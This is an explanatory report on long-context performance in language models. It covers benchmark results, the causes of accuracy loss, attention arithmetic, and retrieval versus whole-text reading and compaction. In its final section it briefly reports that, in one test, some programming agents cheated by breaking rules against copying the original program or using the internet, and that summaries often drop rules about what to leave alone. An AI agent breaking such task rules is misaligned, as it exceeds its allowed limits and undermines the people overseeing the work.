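The average decline across the 26 models was 24.3 per cent. Seven models moved two or more places in the ranking when the range was extended to a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 up to 128,000 tokens is well within the margin of error. Opus's two-point lead up to a million tokens is close to the margin of error.

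The declines in the overall score understate how much length reduces the other abilities, because that score includes the general assessment, which cannot fall. Claude Opus 4.6 declined by 8.5 per cent overall, but by 13 per cent on basic operations and 12 per cent on applications. GLM-4.7 declined by 61 per cent on basic operations and 78 per cent on applications.

In another respect, the declines overstate the problem, because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input longer than a model's window. GPT-5.2 accepts 400,000 tokens, so at the million-token length it received at most about 40 per cent of the text and could not have found a passage in the rest. This greatly affects the overall score, because the results at half a million and a million tokens carry 63 per cent of the weight in the longer range. GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, probably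 because the longer input exceeded its window, since the preceding GLM-4.6 accepts 198,000.

Part of the average decline therefore comes from small windows, not from poor use of large ones. The distinction may not matter much to someone who has a million tokens of text, but it does to anyone who wants to know whether a model uses its own window well. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are better evidence on that question because their windows hold about a million tokens.

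#### Retrieval falls while learning from examples holds

Some abilities decline far more than others as inputs get longer, even when the inputs fit in the window. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85.0 for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens to 49.7 for inputs of up to a million, but it still scored 98.3 on learning from examples over the longer range.

GPT-5.2 had the same pattern. Its retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3 and its question-answering score from 74.9 to 30.5, but over the longer range it scored 98.0 on learning from examples. GLM-5's question-answering score fell by 81 per cent, while its score on learning from examples did not fall.

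The difference makes sense because the tasks differ in how much of the input a model can miss and still answer correctly. An input with thousands of labelled customer complaints has many examples of each category, so a model can overlook half of them, or never receive them, and still classify a new complaint correctly. A retrieval question has one right passage, so a model that misses it gives a wrong answer.

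However, some models get worse at learning from examples as the input gets longer. Over the longer range, the 26 models differed more on this ability than on any other. Scores on code declined little in most models, though they were often modest even at shorter lengths.

A model that does well on one kind of long-context task will not necessarily do well on another. Up to 128,000 tokens, models' rankings on retrieval and code were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Qwen3.6-Plus ranked first on retrieval and 22nd on code, so a software firm that chose a model by its retrieval scores could easily choose the wrong one. Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on basic operations but sixth on applications, while GPT-5.2 ranked third on basic operations and twelfth on applications.

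Models that reason before answering generally declined less. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models lost under 25 per cent overall, while the 11 non-reasoning models lost between 20 and 61 per cent. The models also differ in training, so the comparison does not show that reasoning caused the difference.

A complete run takes about 1.7 billion input tokens for each model, which is one reason such measurements arrive late. Huang and colleagues found that testing at 128,000 tokens alone uses 14.5 per cent as many input tokens and gives nearly the same ranking. This shorter test can help choose which models to test further, but it does not detect a collapse at 256,000 tokens or beyond, so it is not suitable for approving a model for million-token inputs.

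### Harder questions at the same length

ATLAS relies heavily on artificial texts. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses real documents instead, including news, laws, medical texts and program code. It has 1,500 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, on inputs of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Five leading models drafted the questions and answers, and experts checked and corrected them. In a later check of 300 questions, 97.3 per cent had fully correct answers.

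Of 46 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 73.4, followed by GPT-5 at 72.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 69.9. MiniMax-Text-01, which accepts four million tokens, scored 45.0, lower than many models with 128,000-token windows. Every test input would have filled less than a tenth of MiniMax-Text-01's window.

For most models, scores fell as the documents grew, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only slightly, from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. The difficulty of the questions affected its score more than length did, with 84.4 on the easiest questions and 50.8 on the hardest.

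Chen and colleagues also separated questions that depend on one part of a document, such as finding a sentence that breaks a given rule, from those that depend on all of it, such as finding every pair of passages that contradict each other. The leading models they compared scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions that depend on the whole document.

Reasoning before answering helped models trained to do it, raising Claude Sonnet 4's score from 56.1 to 69.9. Llama 3.1 405B had no such training, and telling it to think step by step added only 0.6 points. Tests without reasoning may therefore greatly underestimate the length a model can use with reasoning switched on.

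#### Following citations through 200,000 tokens

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) kept the length fixed and made the search harder. It tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families in October 2026. Each input lists scientific papers with their references, mixed with unrelated text such as Wikipedia passages, novels or source code. The listed papers all appeared on or after 1 April 2026, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

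The papers form separate groups, each connected by citations. The model gets the title of one paper and must determine whether following citations in either direction leads to another. In other versions, it must choose which of four papers is reachable or count all the reachable papers. Dead ends branch off the correct path, so the next step is often unclear. To answer "no" correctly, the model must follow every path from the first paper.

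The next table gives the share of correct answers across all three kinds of question, with inputs of about 200,000 tokens. Path length is the number of papers from start to finish.

| Model | Shortest path tested | Path of 32 papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83–87% (4 papers) | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% (8 papers) | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% (4 papers) | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% (4 papers) | 41% |
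| GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models | 63–66% (4 papers) | 34–42% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy held steady on paths of up to 16 papers, while the accuracy of Luna and the Qwen models had already fallen to between 39 and 48 per cent at eight papers. On yes-or-no questions with paths of 16 or more papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen models almost always answered "no", which is no better than guessing.

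Counting was harder still, and four of the eight models got no counts right. As the groups grew from 100 papers to 250, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 79 per cent to 25 per cent, and that of the other three fell to 5 per cent or less.

An experiment by Tran and Saparov with the multiple-choice questions suggests why. They added a fifth option to each question, "None of these targets is reachable from the source", which was always wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 68 per cent to 14 per cent and the smallest Qwen model from 72 to 15, because both chose the new option in about 85 of 100 cases. The two models also wrote about half as much as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97 per cent. The two weaker models could evidently find the path when they had to, but stopped searching once they could answer "none".

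This matters in ordinary use because people rarely know in advance whether the text contains what they are looking for. If a lawyer asks whether any of 500 contracts conflicts with a new rule, a model that stops searching early will answer "no", and the lawyer can't tell from that answer whether the search was thorough.

Making the input longer had less effect than making the path longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71 per cent at 200,000 tokens, 64 per cent at 500,000 and 60 per cent at 922,000. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38 and 44 per cent. Neither change is statistically significant, but with no more than 100 questions at each length, Gemini's 11-point fall could be either chance or a real decline.

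#### Newer models

GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are newer than the models in these tests and probably do better, but how much better is uncertain. Long-context scores have risen quickly from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.6 over ATLAS's longer range, up from 51.9 for Opus 4.5, partly because the newer model has a larger window. Even Haiku 5.5 scored above 80 per cent in Subquadratic's comparison on AA-LCR, one of the two tests in ATLAS's general assessment.

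The 2026 scores therefore do not establish the limit of what the leading models can do. The order of difficulty among tasks will probably hold for longer than the scores. In *Needle Threading*, *LongBench Pro* and *GraphNIAH*, which together tested models spanning two years, accuracy was highest when the answer was in one place and fell when the model had to follow many steps or cover the whole text.

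### How tokenisers distort comparisons

Test lengths given in tokens depend on the tokeniser, and Chen and colleagues used Qwen's. By Serval's counts for English news, a text of 256,000 Qwen tokens is about 394,000 tokens for current Claude models. A chart that puts a Qwen model and a Claude model at "256k" would compare them on the same text, but that text would take up 54 per cent more tokens in the Claude model's window.

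If a test fills every input to the same count in each model's own tokens, a model whose tokeniser fits more text into each token has to search more text, so equal scores would not mean equal ability.

The tokeniser can also determine whether the whole text fits in the window. If the tester cuts the middle out of a text that is too long, as Huang and colleagues did, the lower score looks like a failure to find information, even though the model never received the missing part.

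Tran and Saparov avoided these problems by giving every model exactly the same prompt and checking its length under three tokenisers. They used OpenAI's published tokeniser for GPT-5.6, Qwen3.5's own for the Qwen models, and Gemma 4's for Gemini, since the two families share one. They built each prompt as follows:

1. Choose a target, such as 200,000 tokens, that covers the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question.
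2. Add unrelated text piece by piece and mix it with the descriptions of the papers.
3. Count the whole prompt with all three tokenisers after each addition.
4. Stop when the next piece would push the highest of the three counts over the target.

The prompt therefore fits every model but reaches the target length under only one tokeniser, so the stated length is an upper limit. By OpenAI's count, a nominal 200,000-token prompt had about 189,000 tokens when the filler was Wikipedia passages and averaged about 155,000 when it was source code. Adding a tokeniser that splits the same text into more tokens, such as that of current Claude models, would have shortened the prompts for every model.

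Roberts and colleagues gave lengths in characters, which makes their results easier to apply to other models but not to other kinds of text. Their figure of 315,000 characters for Gemini 1.5 Pro is for random identifiers, which take up several times as many tokens as the same number of characters of prose.

A company can avoid both conversions by testing the model on its own archive. It could write 100 questions with known answers, including some whose correct answer is "none", and ask each one three times: with only the relevant documents, with half the archive and with all of it. Suppose the model answers 92 questions correctly from the relevant documents, 90 from half the archive and 71 from the whole. Length does not explain the eight mistakes on the short input, but it does explain the drop from 90 to 71, which is too large to be likely by chance. If the company needs 85 per cent accuracy,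 its usable length for these questions is at least half the archive, or 1.5 million characters, but less than the full three million.

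## Why accuracy falls as the input grows

In the company archive example, the model answered 90 of 100 questions correctly from half the archive and only 71 from all of it. The full archive was longer, but the passages with the answers were also in different places, and more contracts resembled the right one. Researchers separate such causes by changing one and keeping the others the same.

### Position

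The best-known explanation is that models overlook the middle of a long input. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this with 2,655 questions people had typed into Google. For each question, they took one Wikipedia passage that contained the answer and added 9, 19 or 29 passages on related subjects without it. They varied the position of the passage with the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages in total, or about 3,000 tokens.

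| Place of the passage with the answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 |
| No passages at all | 56.1 | 48.3 |
| Only the passage with the answer | 88.3 | 76.1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 22 percentage points of accuracy when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, and then did worse than when it was given no passages. Claude 1.3 lost only about three points, so the effect already varied widely between models in 2023. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored within 0.3 points of the 4,000-token version at every position, so a larger window did not help.

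One possible cause is that the question came last. These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a question at the end cannot affect how they process the passages. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the data. This raised the 16,000-token version's accuracy at looking up one of 300 random identifiers from 45.6 per cent at the worst position to 100 per cent. It hardly changed the results with Wikipedia passages, so the order of text and question explains only part of the effect.

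Later studies found other patterns. In *HELMET* (2024), which used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the start. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) offers a partial explanation. The weakness in the middle was greatest when the input filled up to half of the context window. In longer inputs, the advantage of the start faded and the preference for the end grew.

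The effect may also depend on the task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared five positions in the files that tell programming agents how to work and found no weakness in the middle, though the test could have missed a small one.

For short inputs, the position of the answer now has little effect on accuracy in the strongest models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test in October 2026 with newer models and 500 questions in each of four languages. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy in English differed by 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, or about ten questions. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 2.7 points in English but 6.2 in Arabic. Most models were still slightly more accurate when the answer was near the start or end of the input, and reasoning made the DeepSeek models'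 accuracy vary less with position.

This test was easier than the original because Li and colleagues chose the irrelevant documents at random. But accuracy still depended on position when Liu and colleagues tried random passages, so the easier documents alone probably don't explain the drop from 22 points to two. This test used only 20 documents, so the effect could still be larger in an input of a million tokens.

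### Similar and contradictory text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on needle tests that kept the task constant while the input grew. Chroma sells search software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers should select text instead of filling the window. However, it published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

In one test, Chroma hid a sentence in essays or scientific papers and asked models for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The hidden sentence contained the answer, which was to write every week. Chroma tried eight input lengths and 11 positions for the sentence, and found that position had no notable effect. It then changed other features one at a time.

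| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| More surrounding text | Fell |
| A hidden sentence less similar in wording to the question | Fell faster as the input grew |
| One added sentence that resembles the answer | Fell |
| Four such sentences | Fell further, especially in long inputs |
| A hidden sentence on the same subject as the surrounding text | Fell among essays, hardly changed among scientific papers |
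| Surrounding sentences in random order | Rose |

The misleading sentences included advice from a college professor and advice that the author no longer believed. When these were present, GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often replied that they could not find the answer. The wording result is especially informative because the stronger models answered the same questions well when the input was short. Chroma does not explain why models did better when the sentences were in random order.

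Chroma also asked the models 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did better with only the relevant extracts, which averaged about 300 tokens, than with the full histories of about 113,000 tokens. Reasoning improved both results but did not close the gap. This test is closer to ordinary use, but it cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of similar but irrelevant text.

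In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026), Yinuo Liu tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of similar text. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. The rest was either neutral filler, such as random words, or more sentences of the same form. With neutral filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96 per cent of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. With similar sentences, its accuracy was between 11 and 21 per cent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

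That contrast exaggerates the model's weakness. Some of the added sentences gave the river a different code, and nothing in the question identified the right one. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 such sentences on average, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. When inputs of up to 2,048 tokens contained no conflicting code, all five models that Liu tested were right at least 97 per cent of the time, even though other sentences had the same form.

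The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that neutral text does little harm to simple retrieval than it is that similar text does a lot. Contradictions are still a practical problem. If an archive holds three versions of a contract with three different prices, a question about "the price" has three possible answers unless the user names the version.

### Length itself

Another way to isolate the effect of length is to add irrelevant text to a problem that a model can solve. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) did this in *Same Task, More Tokens*, varying the type and position of the padding. The models' reasoning became less accurate at input lengths far below their context limits.

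Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, also checked whether the models could still find the problem in a longer input. They put essays between the facts and the question and, in a separate test, asked the models to repeat both word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, Llama 3.1 8B repeated both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 per cent.

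They then removed other possible causes:

- **Distraction.** They replaced the essays with blank spaces. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell by 48 points.
- **Distance.** They moved the facts next to the question, with the blanks in front. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points.
- **Attention to the padding.** They stopped the model from applying attention to the padding but kept the position numbers as if it were there. Llama still lost 21.1 points on multiple-choice questions.

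Larger closed models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o's score fell by one point on multiple-choice questions and seven on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0's score fell by 3.9 points on multiple-choice questions but rose by 6.2 on mathematics.

Yinuo Liu argues that the third experiment does not measure the effect of length, because hiding the padding leaves a large gap in the position numbers that never occurred in training. In the test with secret codes, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the filler visible did not lower it at all. Padding with blanks also reduces accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1 per cent without padding, 57.5 with about 4,000 tokens of neutral filler and 36.0 with as many blanks.

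The results with essays are more convincing because essays are ordinary text with no gaps. Adding 26,250 tokens of essays to the prompt lowered Mistral 7B's score on school mathematics from 70.6 to 35.5 per cent. When Du and colleagues had the model first copy out the facts and then solve the problem from that copy alone, it scored 66.7 per cent. The model could find the facts, but it reasoned badly when the essays were in its context.

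#### Padding shortens reasoning

Newer models have a related weakness. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy without padding | Accuracy with padding | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
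| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |

The models mostly cut the checking that follows a first answer. To test whether the padding caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. Qwen3-32B stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46 per cent of cases with 16,000 tokens of padding in the input, compared with 21 per cent without padding.

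Forcing a second check helped, but less when the padding was still there. Starting from the same reasoning, Gemma 4 reached 68.3 per cent with the padding and 71.8 per cent without it. In a separate test on 30 problems, padding did the most harm on medium and hard ones. Testing long inputs only with easy questions may therefore miss this effect.

#### One step or two

Extra text also seems to do more harm when an answer requires several facts. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (March 2026), Dhara and Sheth compared SQuAD, where one passage gives the answer, with HotpotQA, where the model has to combine two or more. They kept up to 256 tokens around the answer and added passages from other questions until the input reached 2,048 tokens. On 200 questions from each set, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5 to 57.0 per cent on SQuAD and from 57.5 to 30.5 per cent on HotpotQA,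 a drop about four times as large.

The design may exaggerate this difference. A 256-token extract can leave out the second passage that a HotpotQA question needs. The model can sometimes guess the answer from the one passage it has, but guessing becomes harder as other passages add names and dates. The inputs were also very short by 2026 standards, so the study measures the effect of adding a few passages, not of filling a large window.

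### Attention over more tokens

There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble with long inputs. The operation that turns attention scores into weights is called softmax, and it makes the weights add up to 100 per cent:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose one relevant token scores 8 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Since e⁸ is about 2,981 (e is about 2.718), that token gets as much weight as 2,981 ordinary tokens. This is about 75% of the total weight in an input of 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.3% in an input of a million.

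| Tokens | Weight of the relevant token with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 75% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 13.8 |

The last column uses a rule from *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). For one token to receive half the attention weight among N tokens, its score must exceed every other token's score by about the natural logarithm of N. Each tenfold increase in length therefore raises the required gap by 2.3 points.

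*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, the attention weights must spread out as the number of tokens grows. A model can delay this by making its scores more extreme. But according to *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), if the scores sharpen too slowly as the input grows, attention averages over more and more tokens. If they sharpen too quickly, it uses only the closest match, which would be a poor way to combine several facts.

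The proof shows what must eventually happen but doesn't give the length at which a real model starts to fail. Yinuo Liu's results with neutral filler suggest that the relevant token can keep a large enough lead for simple retrieval at 32,000 tokens, even in a small model. The formula shows why similar text can do more harm than a large amount of unrelated text. In the example with 1,000 tokens, adding one other token with the same high score cuts the relevant token's weight from 75 to 43 per cent, as much as adding almost 3,000 ordinary tokens would.

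Liu measured this competition directly. In short inputs, the attention heads that focused most on the right sentence gave it 51 to 77 per cent of their weight, depending on the model. With similar sentences around it, they gave it 17 to 31 per cent. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, this weight accounted for 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how well the models predicted the code, while length accounted for 2 to 8 per cent. But this is a correlation, because Liu did not change the weights to see whether the answers changed, and much of it comes from inputs with rival codes, where the right answer was unclear.

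### Longer inputs often mean more work

Some of the decline comes from the task getting harder, not from how a model handles length. Counting the penalty clauses in 200 contracts is more work than counting them in 20, for a person as well as a model. Chroma raises this problem with Graphwalks, a test in which the model follows links through a network. A longer input means a larger network, so a lower score could reflect either the length or the extra links.

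A fair test has to vary the input length and the amount of work separately. Suppose the company asks how many of its 2019 contracts have a penalty clause, and runs the test four ways.

| Input | Contracts to check | Tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 contracts from 2019 | 20 | 40,000 | 94% |
| The same 20 among chapters of novels | 20 | 400,000 | 89% |
| The same 20 among 180 contracts from other years | 20 | 400,000 | 80% |
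| 200 contracts from 2019 | 200 | 400,000 | 38% |

In this invented example, extra length lowers accuracy by five points, similar text by another nine and the additional contracts by 42. If the company had tested only the first and last rows, it would have attributed the entire 56-point loss to length. The company should also vary where the relevant contracts appear in the input, so that their position does not affect the comparison.

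Researchers have used such controls on real models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) increased the number of options in each question from 4 to 100, then added irrelevant text in eight ways to isolate the effect of prompt length. Length alone did not generally lower accuracy, although some models did much worse with English padding. In *GraphNIAH*, too, longer citation paths reduced accuracy more than longer inputs did.

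A long copy is less likely to be perfect than a short one, because small error rates compound in copying as they do in counting. This happens even though the task stays equally simple at any length.

Accumulated errors cannot easily explain Chroma's results on copying. Chroma had models copy sequences of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated one word, with a single different word somewhere in the sequence, and scored how closely each copy matched the original. The scores fell as the sequences grew, partly because some models kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit. A constant error rate would have left the scores about the same at every length.

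In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), every model still copied less accurately as strings grew from 128 to about 4,000 symbols. Strings with many repeated parts were especially hard, perhaps because a model that has just copied a repeated part can easily continue from the wrong occurrence of it.

### What training can improve

Models are trained less on long distances between tokens than on short ones. Even a training text of 8,000 tokens has 7,900 pairs that are 100 tokens apart, but only 100 pairs that are 7,900 apart. Most web documents are much shorter, and few long ones require a reader to combine the first page with the last. Du and colleagues link their results to this imbalance, which may also explain why the closed models did better, if their makers trained them on more long texts.

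Experiments support the idea that training causes much of the position effect. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, found that training on tasks requiring long-term recall made models favour the start of the input, while training on tasks that relied on recent items made them favour the end. Training on both produced the weakness in the middle.

Suitable training can also reduce the weakness in the middle of the input. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral 7B on questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each answer depended on one or more segments of about 128 tokens somewhere in the text. This training largely removed the weakness.

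Training has been less successful at reducing the harm that padding does to reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on examples that began with irrelevant text. The model then reasoned for almost as long with 32,000 tokens of padding as without it, but the padding still lowered its accuracy from 96.1 to 93.8 per cent. Before this training, padding had lowered its accuracy from 94.5 to 91.4 per cent.

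One cause appears to be architectural. Most language models process text in a single direction, which Salvatore and colleagues found strengthens the preference for the start of the input. Flan-UL2, an older model that reads its input in both directions, varied in accuracy by only 1.9 points in the 2023 study as the relevant information changed position. That held only for inputs up to 2,048 tokens, the length it was trained on, so reading in both directions did not remove the need for long training texts.

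The other is softmax, which always gives irrelevant tokens some weight. Training can widen the relevant token's lead, but the lead it needs grows with the input. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with entmax, which can give weak tokens a weight of exactly zero, so attention does not have to spread out as the input grows. In DeepSeek's V4 models, an indexer selects a limited number of entries for softmax to compare, however long the input is. This sparse attention may help in a similar way if the indexer selects the relevant entries.

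## What is done with data that does not fit

A model with a window of one million tokens cannot read 10 million tokens at once, however it was trained. When data exceeds the window, or the length that the model uses accurately, a program has to control what the model reads. It can feed in the data piece by piece, pick out passages, replace old text with summaries, let the model search the data with code, or compress the data. These methods lose different information, so one that works for one question can fail on another about the same data.

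### Splitting

A program can cut the data into pieces, as BERT's users do, run the model on each piece with the same question, and combine the answers, for example by adding up counts. If the pieces overlap, the program also has to remove duplicates of items that appear in two pieces. If the data has natural boundaries, the program can cut there instead. CASHEWS, a tool that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built for malware scanners, splits oversized files between complete units of code and looks for smaller units inside any unit that is still too long.

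Splitting a text fails when a fact depends on distant passages that end up in different pieces. Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, for example, consists of letters, diaries and other documents. The captain of the *Demeter* writes in the ship's log that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper cutting later reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm. If the log and the cutting are in different pieces and the question is whom Dracula killed, neither partial answer includes the captain, because he is still alive in the log and the cutting doesn't name the body. The combined list therefore omits him, but still looks complete.

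In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) gave this question to nine existing systems, and none accounted for the deaths on the ship. Their own system, R3Con, identified all 13 victims. It reads every document twice. It first writes a short note on what each document contributes to the question, then rereads each document with the notes on all the others, so it reads the cutting with the captain's plan at hand. On a test with questions about large document collections, removing the notes cut R3Con's accuracy from 70.6 to 52.6 per cent. But the method has to read the entire collection at least twice for every new question.

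### Retrieval

Retrieval selects passages before the model reads anything. A typical system works as follows:

1. Cut the data into passages of a few hundred tokens.
2. Convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. Convert the question in the same way and rank the passages by similarity to it.
4. Give the model the question and the best passages, perhaps ten.

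The model cannot use anything the search missed. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 609 news articles, about 1.2 million tokens, with questions that each needed two to four facts. The ten passages the search ranked highest included at least one needed fact for 82 per cent of the questions, but all of them for only 19 per cent. The search compares each passage with the question separately, so it can easily miss a passage that matters only in combination with another.

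Cutting text into passages also removes information about where it came from. If someone asks which data Smith and colleagues used, the paragraph with the answer may not mention Smith. Banerjee and colleagues tested such questions on sets of 11 research papers. Five leading models scored 59 to 70 out of 100 when they read all 11 papers, but only 51 to 57 with the better of two retrieval methods. The scores come from only 38 questions, but every model did better with the whole text. Putting each paper's title and abstract back around the retrieved paragraphs helped four of the five models. With retrieval, the models also declined to answer 24 to 40 per cent of the questions that had an answer, compared with 13 to 18 per cent when they read everything.

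Embedding searches can also miss rare names and codes. In one example from *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), an embedding search never found the passage with the phrase "Kimi Linear 6×", and the answer scored 5 out of 10. When a keyword search was added, it found the phrase and the score rose to 10.

#### Retrieval or the whole text

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 162 safety questions about three factory machines. The manuals came to about 248,000 tokens, which fitted in the context windows of the two small GPT-5.4 models used in the study.

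| | Whole text | Retrieval by meaning | Retrieval by keyword |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 73.1% | 65.4% | 60.8% |
| Average input tokens | 247,754 | 8,399 | 8,569 |
| Average cost per question | $0.118 | $0.0045 | $0.0046 |
| Average time to answer | 4.7 s | 5.4 s | 5.1 s |

At the full input price, reading everything cost 26 times as much as retrieval by meaning, for a gain of about eight percentage points. The times did not differ significantly. The cost ratio would fall to about three if the manuals came first in every request and the service charged a tenth of the price for cached text. Hamilton and colleagues suggest using retrieval by default, and the whole text when the search seems unreliable or the question needs several passages.

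Retrieval is hardly usable for questions about an entire collection. In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as which companies had higher basic than diluted earnings per share. They extracted the relevant figures into a database and computed the correct answers from it, while the models received only the original documents. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. The running memory is a fixed-size set of notes that the model updates as it reads the documents in pieces.

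| Nominal length (tokens) | Whole text | Running memory | Retrieval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 128,000 | 80.2 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| 1 million | 50.7 | 45.0 | 17.4 |
| 4 million | – | 22.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 million | – | 11.1 | 1.2 |

Some of the longest inputs contained more documents than the number of passages retrieved, so a correct answer was impossible. Reading the whole text worked better wherever it fitted, but its accuracy also fell by almost 30 points between 128,000 and one million tokens. Newer models probably score higher, but retrieving only a few passages will still leave out most of the evidence.

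Retrieval is therefore a good choice for finding single facts in a large collection. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) similarly favours retrieval when the evidence is sparse, and long context windows when it is spread evenly over many documents.

### Summarising as one goes

An agent cannot choose all its passages in advance, because its context grows as it works. Most programming agents therefore use compaction. When the window is nearly full, typically at 90 to 95 per cent, a model summarises the work so far, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the old text. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that agents may also compact earlier, because accuracy falls as the context grows.

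A summary has to be written before it is clear which details will matter later. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that if two different histories lead to the same summary, the agent can no longer tell which of them happened. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) explains that exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions disappear first. For example, a summary may record that a drug works against several proteins but omit the doses that distinguish them.

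#### How much work survives

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent can still finish a task after its history is summarised. They used 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run after a quarter, half or three-quarters of the work and had a model shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. Continuing from the summary, the agent finished only 56.7 per cent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 per cent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

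The test is demanding because the agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed. When the summary left out a result, the agent often repeated the work until it ran out of steps. In other cases, the summary presented a tentative finding as settled, and the agent stopped too early.

Summarising later in a task did more harm in web research but less in programming. In research, success fell from 52.9 per cent when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 34.6 per cent when it came three-quarters of the way through. In programming, it rose from 64.0 to 86.1 per cent. A programming agent's finished work remains in its files after a summary, whereas a research agent's findings exist only in its context.

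This difference also helps explain why *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found little effect on long programming and research-replication tasks. The researchers triggered summaries at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, barely changed, even though GPT-5.4 summarised its work many times at the 160,000-token setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was less robust. On one test, its score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when summaries came at 160,000 tokens instead of 260,000 or more.

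#### Forgotten instructions

The agents could continue their work from summaries, but the summaries often left out the rules. In one of the tests used by Salle and colleagues, an agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, deriving its version from it or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth about two. Each summary builds on the one before it, so a lost rule rarely returns. The missing rules did not cause agents to start cheating, because those that cheated had begun before the first summary.

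Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real programming sessions. The next summary omitted 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

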